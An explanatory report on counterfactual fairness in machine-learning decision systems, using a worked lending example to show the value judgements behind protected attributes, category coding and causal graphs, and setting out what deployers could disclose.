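# Disclosing the value judgements behind counterfactual fairness methods

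## What is counterfactual fairness, and where do value judgements enter it?

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging decisions that computers make, or help to make, about people. A decision meets the standard if the person would have had the same result had their sex, race or other protected characteristic been different, along with everything else that difference would have changed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases. Researchers have since built methods that adjust data, models or predictions to meet the standard or come close to it.

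The decisions in question come from automated decision systems, where a model's output determines or strongly influences what happens to someone, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a judge sees a high risk score beside their name. Developers train the model on records of past cases. If past lenders or police officers treated women or a racial minority worse, the records reflect that treatment and the model learns it. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision must not depend. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, cite the lists of such characteristics in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and Article 3 of the German constitution.

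Deleting the protected attribute from the data often fails to make predictions fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and crash more often. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive or likely to crash than anyone else. An insurer that uses only colour will therefore overcharge that group. If it also uses race, it can work out how much of the preference for red goes with race, remove that part, and price on the aggression that remains (in a linear model, ordinary regression on both variables does this). Real data contain many such stand-ins for protected attributes. Helwegen and Braaksma (2020), in *Fair algorithms in context*, a working paper from Statistics Netherlands, give the example of Dutch language skills, which carry a good deal of information about migration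 background.

Other remedies compare groups. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Equalised odds requires that, among people with the same true outcome, every group gets each prediction at the same rate. Such criteria can conflict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica accused the score's maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination because the score violated equalised odds. Northpointe answered that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Except in special cases, no score can satisfy both criteria. Neither criterion explains why a gap between groups exists, and explaining it requires a claim about causes.

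### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow stands for an assumed influence of one variable on another. If a lender's graph has an arrow from sex to income and another from income to repayment, income is a mediator, a variable through which the protected attribute, sex, influences the outcome. The chain of arrows is a pathway, and every variable downstream of sex is a descendant of sex. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which can make one look like a cause of the other. For example, age influences both whether people are married and what they earn, so married applicants would tend to earn more than single ones even if marriage had no effect on income.

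The graph shows only which influences exist. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its causes in the graph and unmeasured background factors, written U in the literature. One can then simulate an intervention by replacing one variable's equation with a fixed value and recomputing everything downstream. Helwegen and Braaksma illustrate this with altitude and temperature. Heating a whole city does not change its altitude, but moving a beach town to the top of a mountain makes it colder. Altitude therefore influences temperature and not the reverse, even though the correlation between them is symmetric.

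Intervening on a person's race or sex is stranger than moving a town, and some scholars deny that either trait can be a cause. Kusner and colleagues treat such an intervention as shorthand for a set of more specific interventions.

### The definition, and how to compute a counterfactual

Write A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other observed characteristics, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction or decision. Let Ŷ(a) be the result the person gets when A is set to the value a, everything downstream of A follows suit, and U stays as it was. Kusner and colleagues call Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for anyone whose record shows characteristics x and protected attribute a,

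$$\Pr[\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid x, a]$$

for every result y and every value a′ that A can take. The left side is the chance of result y with the person's protected attribute as it is. The right side is the chance of the same result after an intervention that sets the attribute to a′. What stands after the bar is identical on both sides because both concern the same individual. Their observed record is the evidence about their U, and their U stays put while A changes.

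An invented example shows the calculation. A lender models applicants' incomes, in thousands a year, as

income = 30 + 10A + U

where A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and U is everything else that raises or lowers income and that sex does not influence. The lender approves anyone at 40 or above. A woman who earns 34 applies. Computing her counterfactual takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

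1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the record. Since 34 = 30 + 0 + U, her U is 4.
2. Action: replace the value of the protected attribute, here by setting A to 1.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with her own U. Her income becomes 30 + 10 + 4 = 44.

The lender refuses her the loan, but would have approved it if she were a man, because she would then have earned 44. The rule therefore doesn't meet the definition of counterfactual fairness, even though the lender never looks at anyone's sex.

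If the lender now adjusts women's incomes to the men's level by adding 10 to each, her adjusted income is 44 and the lender approves her. The test for every applicant, male or female, is now whether 40 + U is at least 40, meaning whether U is at least zero, so it no longer depends on sex. But the lender had to know her sex to make the adjustment, as the insurer had to know race.

Her counterpart is the same woman with her sex changed, not an actual man with the same income. A man with an income of 34 has a U of −6, so he matches her in income but differs in everything that sex does not explain. Kusner and colleagues insist on distinguishing between changing one person's attribute and comparing two people with similar records. This distinction becomes important when auditors look for shortcuts.

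A predictor that uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute A is always counterfactually fair. Changing A in the second step can alter only what is downstream of A, so the non-descendants keep their values, and so does anything the lender calculates from them. A predictor that uses a descendant of A is counterfactually fair only if its dependence on A cancels out overall, as it does when the lender subtracts the effect of sex from income.

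The usable variables tend to be hidden, because few observed facts about a person are unaffected by their race and sex. Kusner and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They took entrance-exam scores and earlier grades to be biased by race and sex, which left no observed variable to predict from. One of their predictors instead used an inferred quantity they named "knowledge". Another used the part of each student's scores that race and sex did not account for, much as the lender uses U. Both were modestly less accurate than the models that ignored this constraint. Their typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.929 for the predictor that used "knowledge" and 0.918 for the other, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. But the team checked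 for fairness by assuming that one of its causal models was true, so the test could not show whether that model was right.

Nor does the definition require a good predictor, or a generous one. A lender who refuses everybody satisfies it.

### Normative and empirical assumptions

An empirical assumption is a belief about how the world works, which evidence could in principle support or refute. A normative assumption is a judgement about what ought to count as fair, which data alone cannot settle. In the lending example, the assumption that being a man adds 10,000 a year to income is empirical, because wage data can help establish whether the figure is 10,000, 5,000 or zero. The assumption that the lender should disregard this difference is normative. A sceptic can object that the woman has only 34,000 a year to repay with, so treating her income as 44,000 exposes the lender to a loss and her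 to a debt she may struggle to carry. Findings about the wage gap cannot resolve this objection. A defender has to argue that the woman, who already earns less because of her sex, should not also be refused credit because of that gap.

Bothmann and colleagues describe this as a decision about who bears responsibility. A society may choose to bear the consequences of a protected attribute and keep them out of decisions about individuals. But a person's education or address has more than one cause, so which consequences society should bear is a matter for social negotiation. On their account, a fair decision process needs answers to three normative questions before anyone builds a model: what makes two people equal for the task at hand (Aristotle's "worthiness"), which attributes, if any, are protected, and how treatment should vary with worthiness.

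Bothmann and colleagues ask the modeller to approximate a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, a name that makes the value judgement explicit. In this world, protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Where Kusner and colleagues change the person's group and keep the world's causal relations, Bothmann and colleagues keep the person's group and remove those effects, then train and test the model on data that approximate the altered world. They argue that predictions made this way also satisfy counterfactual fairness "in a certain sense". Someone still has to choose that world over similar ones, such as a world in which women and men earn the same for the same hours but work different hours.

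A well-known case from university admissions involves both sorts of assumption. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Within departments, the rates were roughly equal, but a larger share of the women had applied to the most selective departments. The claim that sex influences admission through choice of department is empirical and well supported, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is acceptable. Loftus and colleagues note that the original study attributed women's applications to crowded and poorly funded fields to their socialisation and education. Applicants had some say in where they applied but none in the society they grew up in, and Loftus and colleagues conclude that defining fairness here involves value judgements.

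The line between empirical and normative judgements is not entirely clear, because some assumptions about the world cannot be tested. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. In the lending example, an untestable assumption can determine whether the rule counts as fair. Suppose U is spread evenly around zero, in the same way for both sexes. A rival model in which women earn 30 − U, while men still earn 40 + U, gives the same spread of incomes for each sex, so no income data could tell the two models apart. Under the rival model, the woman on 34 has a U of −4, and her male counterpart earns 36. He would also be below the threshold, so the original rule treated her fairly. Most people would pick the first model, sensibly reasoning that whatever helps a woman earn more would probably help a man too, but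 that is a conjecture and should be labelled as one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a review from 2026, goes further and treats a causal graph as a way to represent a worldview.

Researchers routinely list the mathematical assumptions behind an algorithm but seldom state the normative ones. Cooper (2020) argues in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* that both kinds limit where a method applies. One of Cooper's examples is a proposal to make predictions fairer by collecting more data about the disadvantaged group only. The mathematics is sound, but the proposal assumes that collecting data is harmless, even though the groups in question are already under more surveillance than others. Cooper wants researchers to state such assumptions and vary them, as they would a technical assumption, to see whether the conclusion still holds. Some developers of causal methods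 now ask users to do part of this work. For example, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) tells practitioners to consider their own normative positions, check the causal graph for the case at hand, and expect possible harm from "mindless use".

For a modeller who sets out to build a counterfactually fair system, the choices come in roughly this order:

1. Attributes: which characteristics must make no difference to the result (normative; Kusner and colleagues take the answer as given).
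2. Graph: which variables influence which, and through what equations (empirical, with untestable parts).
3. Unfair pathways: whether to remove every influence of the attribute or only some (normative).
4. Adjustment: how to remove the influence, and to which group's level (partly technical, partly normative).
5. Decision rule: what prediction is good enough for a yes (normative, within what the evidence on risk allows).

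The woman's loan depends on all five. If being a man adds 5 to income instead of 10, her adjusted figure is 39 and the lender refuses her. The lender also refuses her if the threshold is 45. The first change corrects a factual claim and the second changes a policy, but her refusal letter could be the same in both cases.

### How far the methods are in use

Published evidence suggests that counterfactual fairness is hardly used outside research. In *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 workshop paper from Amazon, Mahajan introduces a software library for causal fairness metrics and writes that such metrics are "rarely used in practice". They are harder to compute than ordinary statistics, some cannot be computed from observational data alone, and people disagree over the causal graph. The library computes the metrics but leaves the choice of graph to its users. *FairPFN* (2025), which presents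 another tool, similarly objects that the original method requires comprehensive knowledge of the causal model, which few organisations can have.

Fairness work of other kinds has become more common in industry. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. In the earlier studies, fairness testing was mostly improvised, often by a lone enthusiast or after a public embarrassment. In the recent ones, many practitioners describe established in-house procedures, though they often still lack the training and support to carry them out well. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 of 26 interviewees used standard performance metrics as a proxy for fairness, and three reported explicit fairness metrics. de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025),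 in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at one large South American software company and found mostly ad hoc checks, along with definitions of fairness that staff found hard to interpret and apply. These interview samples are small, and none of the three works was designed to count causal methods. Still, when so few practitioners report explicit fairness metrics of any kind, a metric that first requires an agreed causal graph is unlikely to be widespread.

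Causal fairness methods have come closest to real use in the Netherlands, where a government body has twice tried them on real records. Helwegen and Braaksma report an experiment with more than 90,000 detailed profiles of people who had received welfare or been convicted of receiving it unlawfully. The aim was to predict unlawful claims without letting ethnicity influence the prediction. The team drew on the literature and on interviews with social researchers at Statistics Netherlands and the municipality of Amsterdam, and used the data only for research. Helwegen and Braaksma list many obstacles to deployment, including the need for rich data that include the sensitive attribute, a team with legal, subject and technical knowledge, and someone with the authority to decide what counts as sensitive. They suggest that an elected councillor might be better placed to make that decision than a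 developer, who has an interest in accuracy.

Three years later, Statistics Netherlands published *The role of causal modelling in official statistics* (2023), which applied counterfactual fairness to the records of 297,035 pupils whom Dutch schools had sorted into secondary tracks at about the age of twelve. The team built a causal graph from 18 earlier studies, then simplified it to make the analysis tractable. They did not decide which influences of ethnicity were unfair, but recommended discussing that with teachers and experts, and meanwhile tried several combinations of pathways. The team described the analysis as exploratory and warned against judging the Dutch school system on such a simplified graph, and neither Dutch project was used to make decisions about real people.

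Designers of methods meant for deployment tend to drop the causal model. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a test for systems that score job applicants, in which the auditor neutralises the features that act as proxies for a protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. The auditor only needs to be able to query the system, and according to the paper, this narrowing makes the method usable "as an audit rather than a research artifact". *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which studies credit decisions, pairs each applicant with someone from the other group whose finances are similar, and explicitly makes no claim of causal validity for the result.

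So there are few, if any, real cases that show how deployers (the organisations that use such systems on people) explain a counterfactual adjustment, or what happens when they do. The proposals for disclosure are at the same early stage. *Causal Humility* (2026) offers a "Causal Card" for recording competing graphs and the assumptions behind a fairness claim. It fills one in for a standard set of income data, but notes that the example does not justify real-world deployment. Anyone writing disclosure rules now therefore has little practice to draw on, which makes the rules harder to get right but easier to adopt, since deployers have few settled habits to change. The people who would fill in the forms may also never have used an explicit fairness metric, let alone a structural equation.

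The simpler tests need disclosure as much as the full method does, because they require a value judgement even without a causal graph. To pair applicants by their finances, an auditor must decide which financial features ought to determine creditworthiness. In the lending example, an auditor who chooses income would pair the woman earning 34 with a man earning 34, see that the lender refuses both, and report no discrimination. The full calculation compares her with the man she would have been, who earns 44 and gets the loan. The auditor who matched on income has in effect decided that the lender need not account for the pay gap. That position is defensible, but readers of the audit cannot assess it unless the auditor states it.

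## What should be disclosed about the protected attributes?

A claim of counterfactual fairness holds only for the attributes that someone chose to protect. Kusner and colleagues treat that choice as an input, so their definition works with any list. A lender that protects sex but not disability can satisfy it while rejecting applicants for being disabled. Even a one-word entry such as "race" does not specify which races the data distinguish, how each person's race was recorded, or what it would mean for that person to be of another race.

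### Which attributes, and on whose authority

Most lists of protected attributes start from the law, but laws differ. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compares human rights charters from around the world with US lending law and EU employment law. All of them cover race and religion. Property or wealth appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in four regional charters, but not in the US lending rules, which instead cover marital status and the receipt of public assistance. That omission makes sense because a bank can hardly ignore wealth when it lends. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "attributes protected by law" unless the deployer names the law. A deployer may also go beyond the law on ethical grounds, and should then say who decided. Helwegen and Braaksma, for example, suggest that an elected councillor might decide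 what counts as sensitive.

Convenience seems to shape researchers' choice of protected attributes as much as principle does. Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments in 142 publications, which drew on 36 datasets. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability, but no experiment used it. Privacy law partly explains these gaps, since it restricts the collection of such data. Simson and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, because researchers also neglected socioeconomic data they had. A deployer that leaves out religion because it has no records of it should say so. Otherwise, readers may assume that the deployer judged religion irrelevant.

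A method that works for one protected attribute doesn't necessarily work for another. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, objects to writing "A" for the protected attribute and adding "e.g., race or gender", as if the choice of attribute made no difference. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, so removing addresses from the data would remove much more information about race than about gender. Wang asks for an explicit justification whenever a method is carried over from one attribute to another, but doesn't demand a separate method for each.

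### How the categories are drawn

The definition requires the same result for every value the protected attribute can take, so how the modeller codes the attribute determines which comparisons the modeller makes. In the lending example, suppose two equally large minorities earn 16 and 4 less than the majority, whose incomes are 40 + U. If the lender codes everyone as white or non-white, the minorities earn 10 less on average, and the lender adds 10 to each of their incomes. It then refuses an applicant from the first minority who earns 26, because her adjusted income is 36 when it should be 42. It approves an applicant from the second who earns 34, because his adjusted income is 44 when it should be 38. Readers can't detect either error if the lender reports only that it "adjusted for race".

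Researchers rarely explain such choices. For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers dealing with race that were published between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Only 13 gave any reason for their treatment of racial categories. Twenty-four papers used specific categories, in 14 different schemes, most often a plain division into Black and white. Three of the 24 stated how they classified multiracial people. One labelled them "mixed", one put them under "other" and one left them out. Some researchers gave purely technical reasons for their choices, such as an algorithm that accepts only two groups. One team had no sensitive attribute in its data and used the first yes/no column instead.

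The newer survey by Simson and colleagues found much the same with COMPAS, the reoffending data discussed earlier, which sort people into six racial categories. Fifty-nine papers gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled race. One kept all six categories, 38 discarded some groups and 20 merged them. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. Only the paper that kept all six categories retained Asian and Native American people as separate groups. Those groups are tiny in the data, so a researcher may have good statistical reasons to drop them. A deployer is in a different position, because the system will still score Native American defendants or loan applicants.

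The way racial categories are defined may affect a model's error rates even when its overall accuracy barely changes. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, trained six versions of a model that predicts reoffending on COMPAS data. None used race as an input. They differed only in whose records were included in the training data, following different readings of schemes such as "white/non-white". Overall accuracy ranged only from 67.4% to 68.0%, but the share of people wrongly flagged as future reoffenders, among those who did not reoffend, ranged from 34.8% to 41.6% for Black people and from 15.8% to 22.8% for Hispanic people. The Hispanic percentages are consistent with a group of only 57 people, so that range may reflect a difference of four individuals. The range for Black people is harder to dismiss because they are a much larger group in these data.

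Simson and colleagues ran a broader test on records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine papers had used these records in seven different ways, varying the version of the data, the protected attribute (age, job or marital status) and the ages at which they divided old from young. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them by accuracy and by fairness. The accuracy rankings were similar across set-ups, with an average correlation of about 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings), but the fairness rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.04. The fairness measure was equalised odds, not counterfactual fairness, and coding was only one of the things that varied. Even so, the results suggest that which model ranks as fairest in such a comparison depends largely on how the data were prepared.

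Combinations of attributes need the same care. Suppose that majority women earn 10 less than majority men, minority men 4 less, and minority women 20 less. A lender that measures the sex gap among majority applicants and the ethnic gap among men will add 14 to a minority woman's income. If she earns 23, this raises her to 37 and the lender refuses her. The full correction of 20 would have put her at 43. Wang stresses that the harm Black women experience is distinct, not just racism and sexism added together. The usual objection is that there are too many combinations, since six racial categories, two sexes and four age bands already make 48 groups, some of them nearly empty. Wang answers that nobody needs all of them and that knowledge of the setting should narrow the choice. That is reasonable, but the selection is then another judgement to disclose.

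### How anyone knows who belongs to a group

People may state their own group, an official may record it, or software may guess it. These sources can disagree. Mickel cites research on the 2010 US census in which Puerto Ricans and Dominicans often described their race differently from how others in the US would have classified them. The US government counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, so an audit that uses its categories cannot detect discrimination against them. Mickel tried to find out who had decided each person's race in COMPAS, but found no record of it.

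The right source of data on a protected attribute depends on how the discrimination works. If recruiters reject people who look or sound foreign to them, the recruiter's impression matters more than the applicant's own description. If the disadvantage built up over a childhood in poor schools, family background may matter more than either. Whatever the source, its users should check that it contains the information they think it does. Simson and colleagues found that ten of 22 papers using a popular set of German credit records reported extracting people's sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

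Many organisations hold no such records and infer group membership from names and addresses. Upturn's *Imperfect Inferences* (2022) describes the dispute between supporters, who want companies to use inference to find and address discrimination, and sceptics, who point to its inaccuracy and to problems with the categories themselves. The errors can do more damage than a single accuracy figure suggests. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of a lender's applicants and earns 10 less than the majority on average, and software classifies 90% of each group correctly. Of 10,000 applicants, it will label 1,800 as minority, but only 900 of those will belong to the minority. Because the other half belong to the majority, the gap that the lender measures shrinks from 10 to about 4.9, if the errors are unrelated to income. When the lender adds this gap to the income of a minority applicant who earns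 34, she reaches only 38.9 and is refused, even if the software classified her correctly.

The disclosure should give an error rate for each group and the group's share of the applicants. Calculating those rates requires comparing the guessed attributes with what some people say about themselves. Upturn's study used information that Uber customers had agreed to share for research. Error rates also go out of date at different speeds. Wang notes that age changes predictably and gender unpredictably, while race usually stays the same but depends on context.

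An organisation might prefer to avoid these difficulties by not recording protected attributes. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that systems that ignore race will reflect the racial inequality of the society that produced their data, while systems that use race must rely on categories that are unequal by definition. Counterfactual adjustment falls on the second side of this dilemma because it needs to know each applicant's group.

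### Causes of a protected attribute

Protected attributes can have causes. Kusner and colleagues give the example of race, which depends on the mother's race. Changing an applicant's race in the model leaves the mother's race unchanged, because the mother's race is upstream. A lender could therefore approve only applicants with white mothers and still pass a test that protects just the applicant's own race. The obvious remedy is to protect the mother's race as well. A list of protected attributes is ancestrally closed if it includes every cause of those attributes shown in the causal graph, and Kusner and colleagues wrote that one should typically expect a list to be closed in this way.

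Some researchers took closure for a requirement. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that it was "never a fundamental property" of the standard. Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, accepts the blame for a confusing paragraph that grew out of a discussion with reviewers. Closure doesn't always make sense. For example, smoking can cause disability. If a life insurer treats disability as protected, closure would also forbid it to consider whether applicants smoke, which few people would demand.

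Silva's own position is that modellers may revise their list of protected attributes after seeing the causal graph, adding some, all or none of the causes. What counts as a protected attribute is a value judgement, and Silva holds that no automated procedure should make it. Software that adds every cause by default would take that decision away from people, and leaving them all out without telling users has much the same effect, since the influence of an unprotected cause can remain in the predictions. In practice, the software should list the causes and a named person should decide whether to protect each one.

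### What it means to change someone's sex or race

Counterfactual fairness methods assume that a modeller can change a person's sex or race and still be talking about the same person. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that such a change has no clear meaning. They dispute modularity, the assumption that one can alter any single mechanism in a causal graph without changing the others. The lender's calculation relies on this assumption, because setting A to 1 makes sense only if sex is separate from its influence on income.

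Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. They argue that Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, even though individual Catholics may skip it, so it is wrong to draw a causal arrow in either direction between "Catholic" and "attends Sunday Mass". If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, a modular graph would still treat "Catholic" as the same category with the same effects, which is absurd. They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions case, where the usual graph shows sex influencing the choice of department. On their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. A graph that separates the two reduces sex to a bodily trait, and so leaves out what makes sex discrimination worse than an arbitrary dislike of, say, people with large feet.

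Kohler-Hausmann had already raised the objection about race. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), the argument is that race cannot be isolated from things like socioeconomic status and school performance, so it makes no sense to call a decision "directly caused" by race. Abdu and colleagues, who also cite Kasirzadeh and Smart's 2021 paper on the misuse of counterfactuals, reduce the problem to two questions: how similar the imagined world must be to ours, and what makes someone a member of a different racial group.

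Some answers to the objection are too quick. Nobody can change an adult's race in an experiment, but Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers cannot make people smoke either, and they still estimate the effects of smoking. Silva dismisses as an "old favorite zombie" the argument that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause because race has many parts and no single intervention controls them all. That argument fails, since one part, such as the name on a CV, can affect a decision. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the stronger claim that the supposed effects of sex and race are parts of them. Three other replies are more serious.

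One proposal, which Mossé and colleagues attribute to Greiner and Rubin, is to change how the decision-maker perceives the person. In the best-known experiment of this kind, which they also describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Only the signal that the employer receives has to change. This works well for detecting a biased recruiter but badly for a lender whose rule never looks at sex. Changing the sex on the woman's form would leave her income at 34, and the test would detect no problem.

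Another reply, from Sen and Wasow, is to treat race as a bundle of components and change some of them. Mossé and colleagues develop this into a formal method. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. These explanations are compatible because crimson is a way of being red. Mossé and colleagues similarly treat race as a summary of more specific features, such as name, schooling and family history. An explicit rule, called an alignment, specifies which combinations of features count as which race. Changing someone's race then means changing the underlying features. The modeller keeps race and its components in separate models to avoid having to assume that they are independent.

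The method requires that different ways of bringing about the same change in a protected attribute have the same, or nearly the same, effect on the outcome. Income may well violate this condition. Suppose men earn 10 more than women, 4 from higher pay for the same work and 6 from longer hours. For a woman who earns 34, a modeller who changes only her pay finds that she would earn 38 as a man, while one who also changes her hours finds 44. There is then no single answer to what she would earn as a man. Mossé and colleagues accept that modellers still have to make value judgements about which comparison matters, and they aim to let others see and dispute those judgements.

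The last reply is to change the effects of the attribute instead, as in the FiND world of Bothmann and colleagues, where the applicant remains a woman but earns no less for it. This removes the question of whether she would still be herself as a man. It doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because someone still has to separate sex from its effects, and they would ask what "woman" means once those effects are gone. But it is easier to defend as a description of an ideal, since many people hope for a world in which sex means less than it does now.

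The choice between these replies can decide whether the lender's original rule, which approves anyone at 40 or above, treated the woman on 34 fairly:

| What changes | Her income | Loan | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex as the lender perceives it | 34 | Refused | Fair |
| Her pay for the same work | 38 | Refused | Fair |
| Her pay and her hours | 44 | Approved | Unfair |
| The world, so that sex affects neither (everyone at men's level) | 44 | Approved | Unfair |

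The objection is therefore strongest against unexplained claims about what would have happened "if she were a man", and weaker against a modeller who says exactly what changed and doesn't claim that sex consists only of that. The two camps also ask modellers for similar things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask for diagrams of what makes up a social category, as a basis for arguing about which treatment is wrongful, and Mossé and colleagues ask for a written alignment. A deployer can supply the relevant statement without settling whether race and sex are causes.

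### Items for the disclosure record

1. List: every protected attribute, any combinations that the adjustment treats as separate groups, and the person or body that chose them.
2. Basis: the named law or the ethical reason behind each entry, and the reason for using the same method on different attributes.
3. Coding: the categories, the number of people in each, any groups that the modeller merged, and the treatment of people who fit several categories or none.
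4. Source: whether membership comes from people's own statements, from someone else's record or from inference, and when the data date from.
5. Error rate of inferred membership: a figure for each group, the group's share of the population, and the data behind the check. If nobody has checked, the record should say so.
6. Exclusions: the attributes, groups, combinations and causes of protected attributes that the modeller left out, each with a reason. "We have no data on this" is an acceptable reason if it is true.
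7. Meaning of the imagined change: what changes and what stays fixed, in words that an applicant could understand. The lender might write: "We estimated what this applicant would earn with a man's pay and hours, and left her occupation as it is."

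## What should be disclosed about the causal graph?

The lender's records show that the men who apply earn 10 more on average than the women. They don't show how much of that gap is an effect of sex, and counterfactual fairness requires the lender to remove only that part. As noted earlier, the lender refuses the applicant who earns 34 if that part is 5 instead of 10. The size of that part depends on the causal graph, so an applicant who can't see the graph can't dispute the adjustment.

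Sex may account for only part of the income gap between male and female applicants, even though nothing that happens in a career changes anyone's sex at birth, because the gap can also depend on who applies. Suppose the male applicants have more work experience than the female ones, and that experience accounts for 5 of the 10. If the women lost those years to childcare, being a woman reduced their experience and therefore their income, so the whole 10 is an effect of sex. If instead the female applicants are earlier in their careers because the lender advertised on a platform popular with young women, our applicant would have had the same experience had she been a man, and the right adjustment is 5.

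Every woman who earns at least 30 but less than 35 gets a loan under the childcare explanation and is turned down under the advertising one. The choice of explanation affects no one else. Distortions caused by who ends up in the data are called selection bias, and they are hard to avoid. According to Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, people's protected attributes almost always affect whether they appear in a dataset.

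### What an arrow claims, and what a missing arrow claims

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from sex to experience means that sex may influence experience, by an amount that has yet to be estimated and could be tiny, whereas omitting it means that the effect is exactly zero. Suppose national figures on career breaks suggest that childcare explains 2 of the 5. A lender can use those figures to adjust by 7 and approve the applicant at 41 only if its graph includes the arrow. The direction of an arrow can also be a strong claim, because it excludes influence the other way.

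The number of claims grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and for each pair the modeller asserts an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. The modeller usually also asserts that no hidden cause affects both variables in a pair. Variables left out of the graph are even easier to overlook. *Causal Humility* gives the example of data that record people's education but not their unequal access to it. Education then looks like a personal qualification, and the explanation leaves out the institutions that produced the differences.

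An analysis of COMPAS by Fawkes and colleagues shows how much removing a single arrow from a causal graph can change a result. The COMPAS data record only reported reoffending, so they miss reoffenders who escape detection. The team calculated how wrong a model's error rates could be as the share of undetected reoffenders grows. When the graph had an arrow from characteristics other than race to detection, each error rate could lie anywhere in a range that widened as that share grew. The team then removed the arrow, which amounts to assuming that all reoffenders of the same race are equally likely to be caught, whatever their age or address. With the same data, the range for the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom the model rates as safe) shrank to a single value, however many reoffenders had escaped detection. The team warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false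 sense of security, and advises analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible so that they can see which later ones drive the result.

### Why several graphs can fit the same data

Suppose neighbourhood and savings are correlated in a dataset, but the correlation vanishes among people with the same income. Three causal graphs fit this pattern. Neighbourhood might influence income, which influences savings. Savings might influence income, by paying for training, and income might influence where people live. Or income might influence both. No amount of data on these three variables can separate the three graphs, which statisticians call Markov equivalent. The data can rule out a fourth graph, in which neighbourhood and savings each influence income, because it predicts that the two would be uncorrelated overall but correlated among people with the same income.

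The childcare and advertising explanations also fit the lender's figures on sex, experience and income equally well. To choose between them, the lender needs other evidence, such as surveys that follow men's and women's careers over time or data on who its advertisements reached.

Causal discovery algorithms search for graphs that match the correlations in a dataset. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs for just ten variables. The algorithms therefore need background knowledge to narrow the search, such as the fact that a person's sex comes before their job. Whoever supplies that knowledge is making claims about the world, and these should be disclosed along with the resulting graph.

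### How far conclusions depend on the graph

Valério and colleagues built a procedure to measure this dependence. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and collect every graph that fits. If an arrow appears in a share *p* of the graphs, they score its uncertainty as

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An arrow's entropy is 0 if the arrow appears in all or none of the graphs and 1 if it appears in half of them. The graph entropy is the average over all arrows. Each person's counterfactual is then calculated under every graph to record how often the decision changes.

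They tested the procedure with five sets of background knowledge on 1,000 simulated people, each with a two-valued protected attribute and two other features. The table gives the results for a logistic regression, one of their three classifiers. The last column gives the share of rejected people whom the classifier would accept if their protected attribute changed from 0 to 1, with the range that covers 95% of the graphs.

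| Background knowledge | Graph entropy | Rejected people who would be accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 20.5% (0 to 60.0%) |
| The attribute comes before both features | 0.37 | 57.9% (50.0 to 66.7%) |
| A stricter causal order | 0.15 | 57.6% (50.0 to 62.6%) |
| No arrow from the attribute to feature 1 | 0.54 | 0.4% (0 to 6.7%) |
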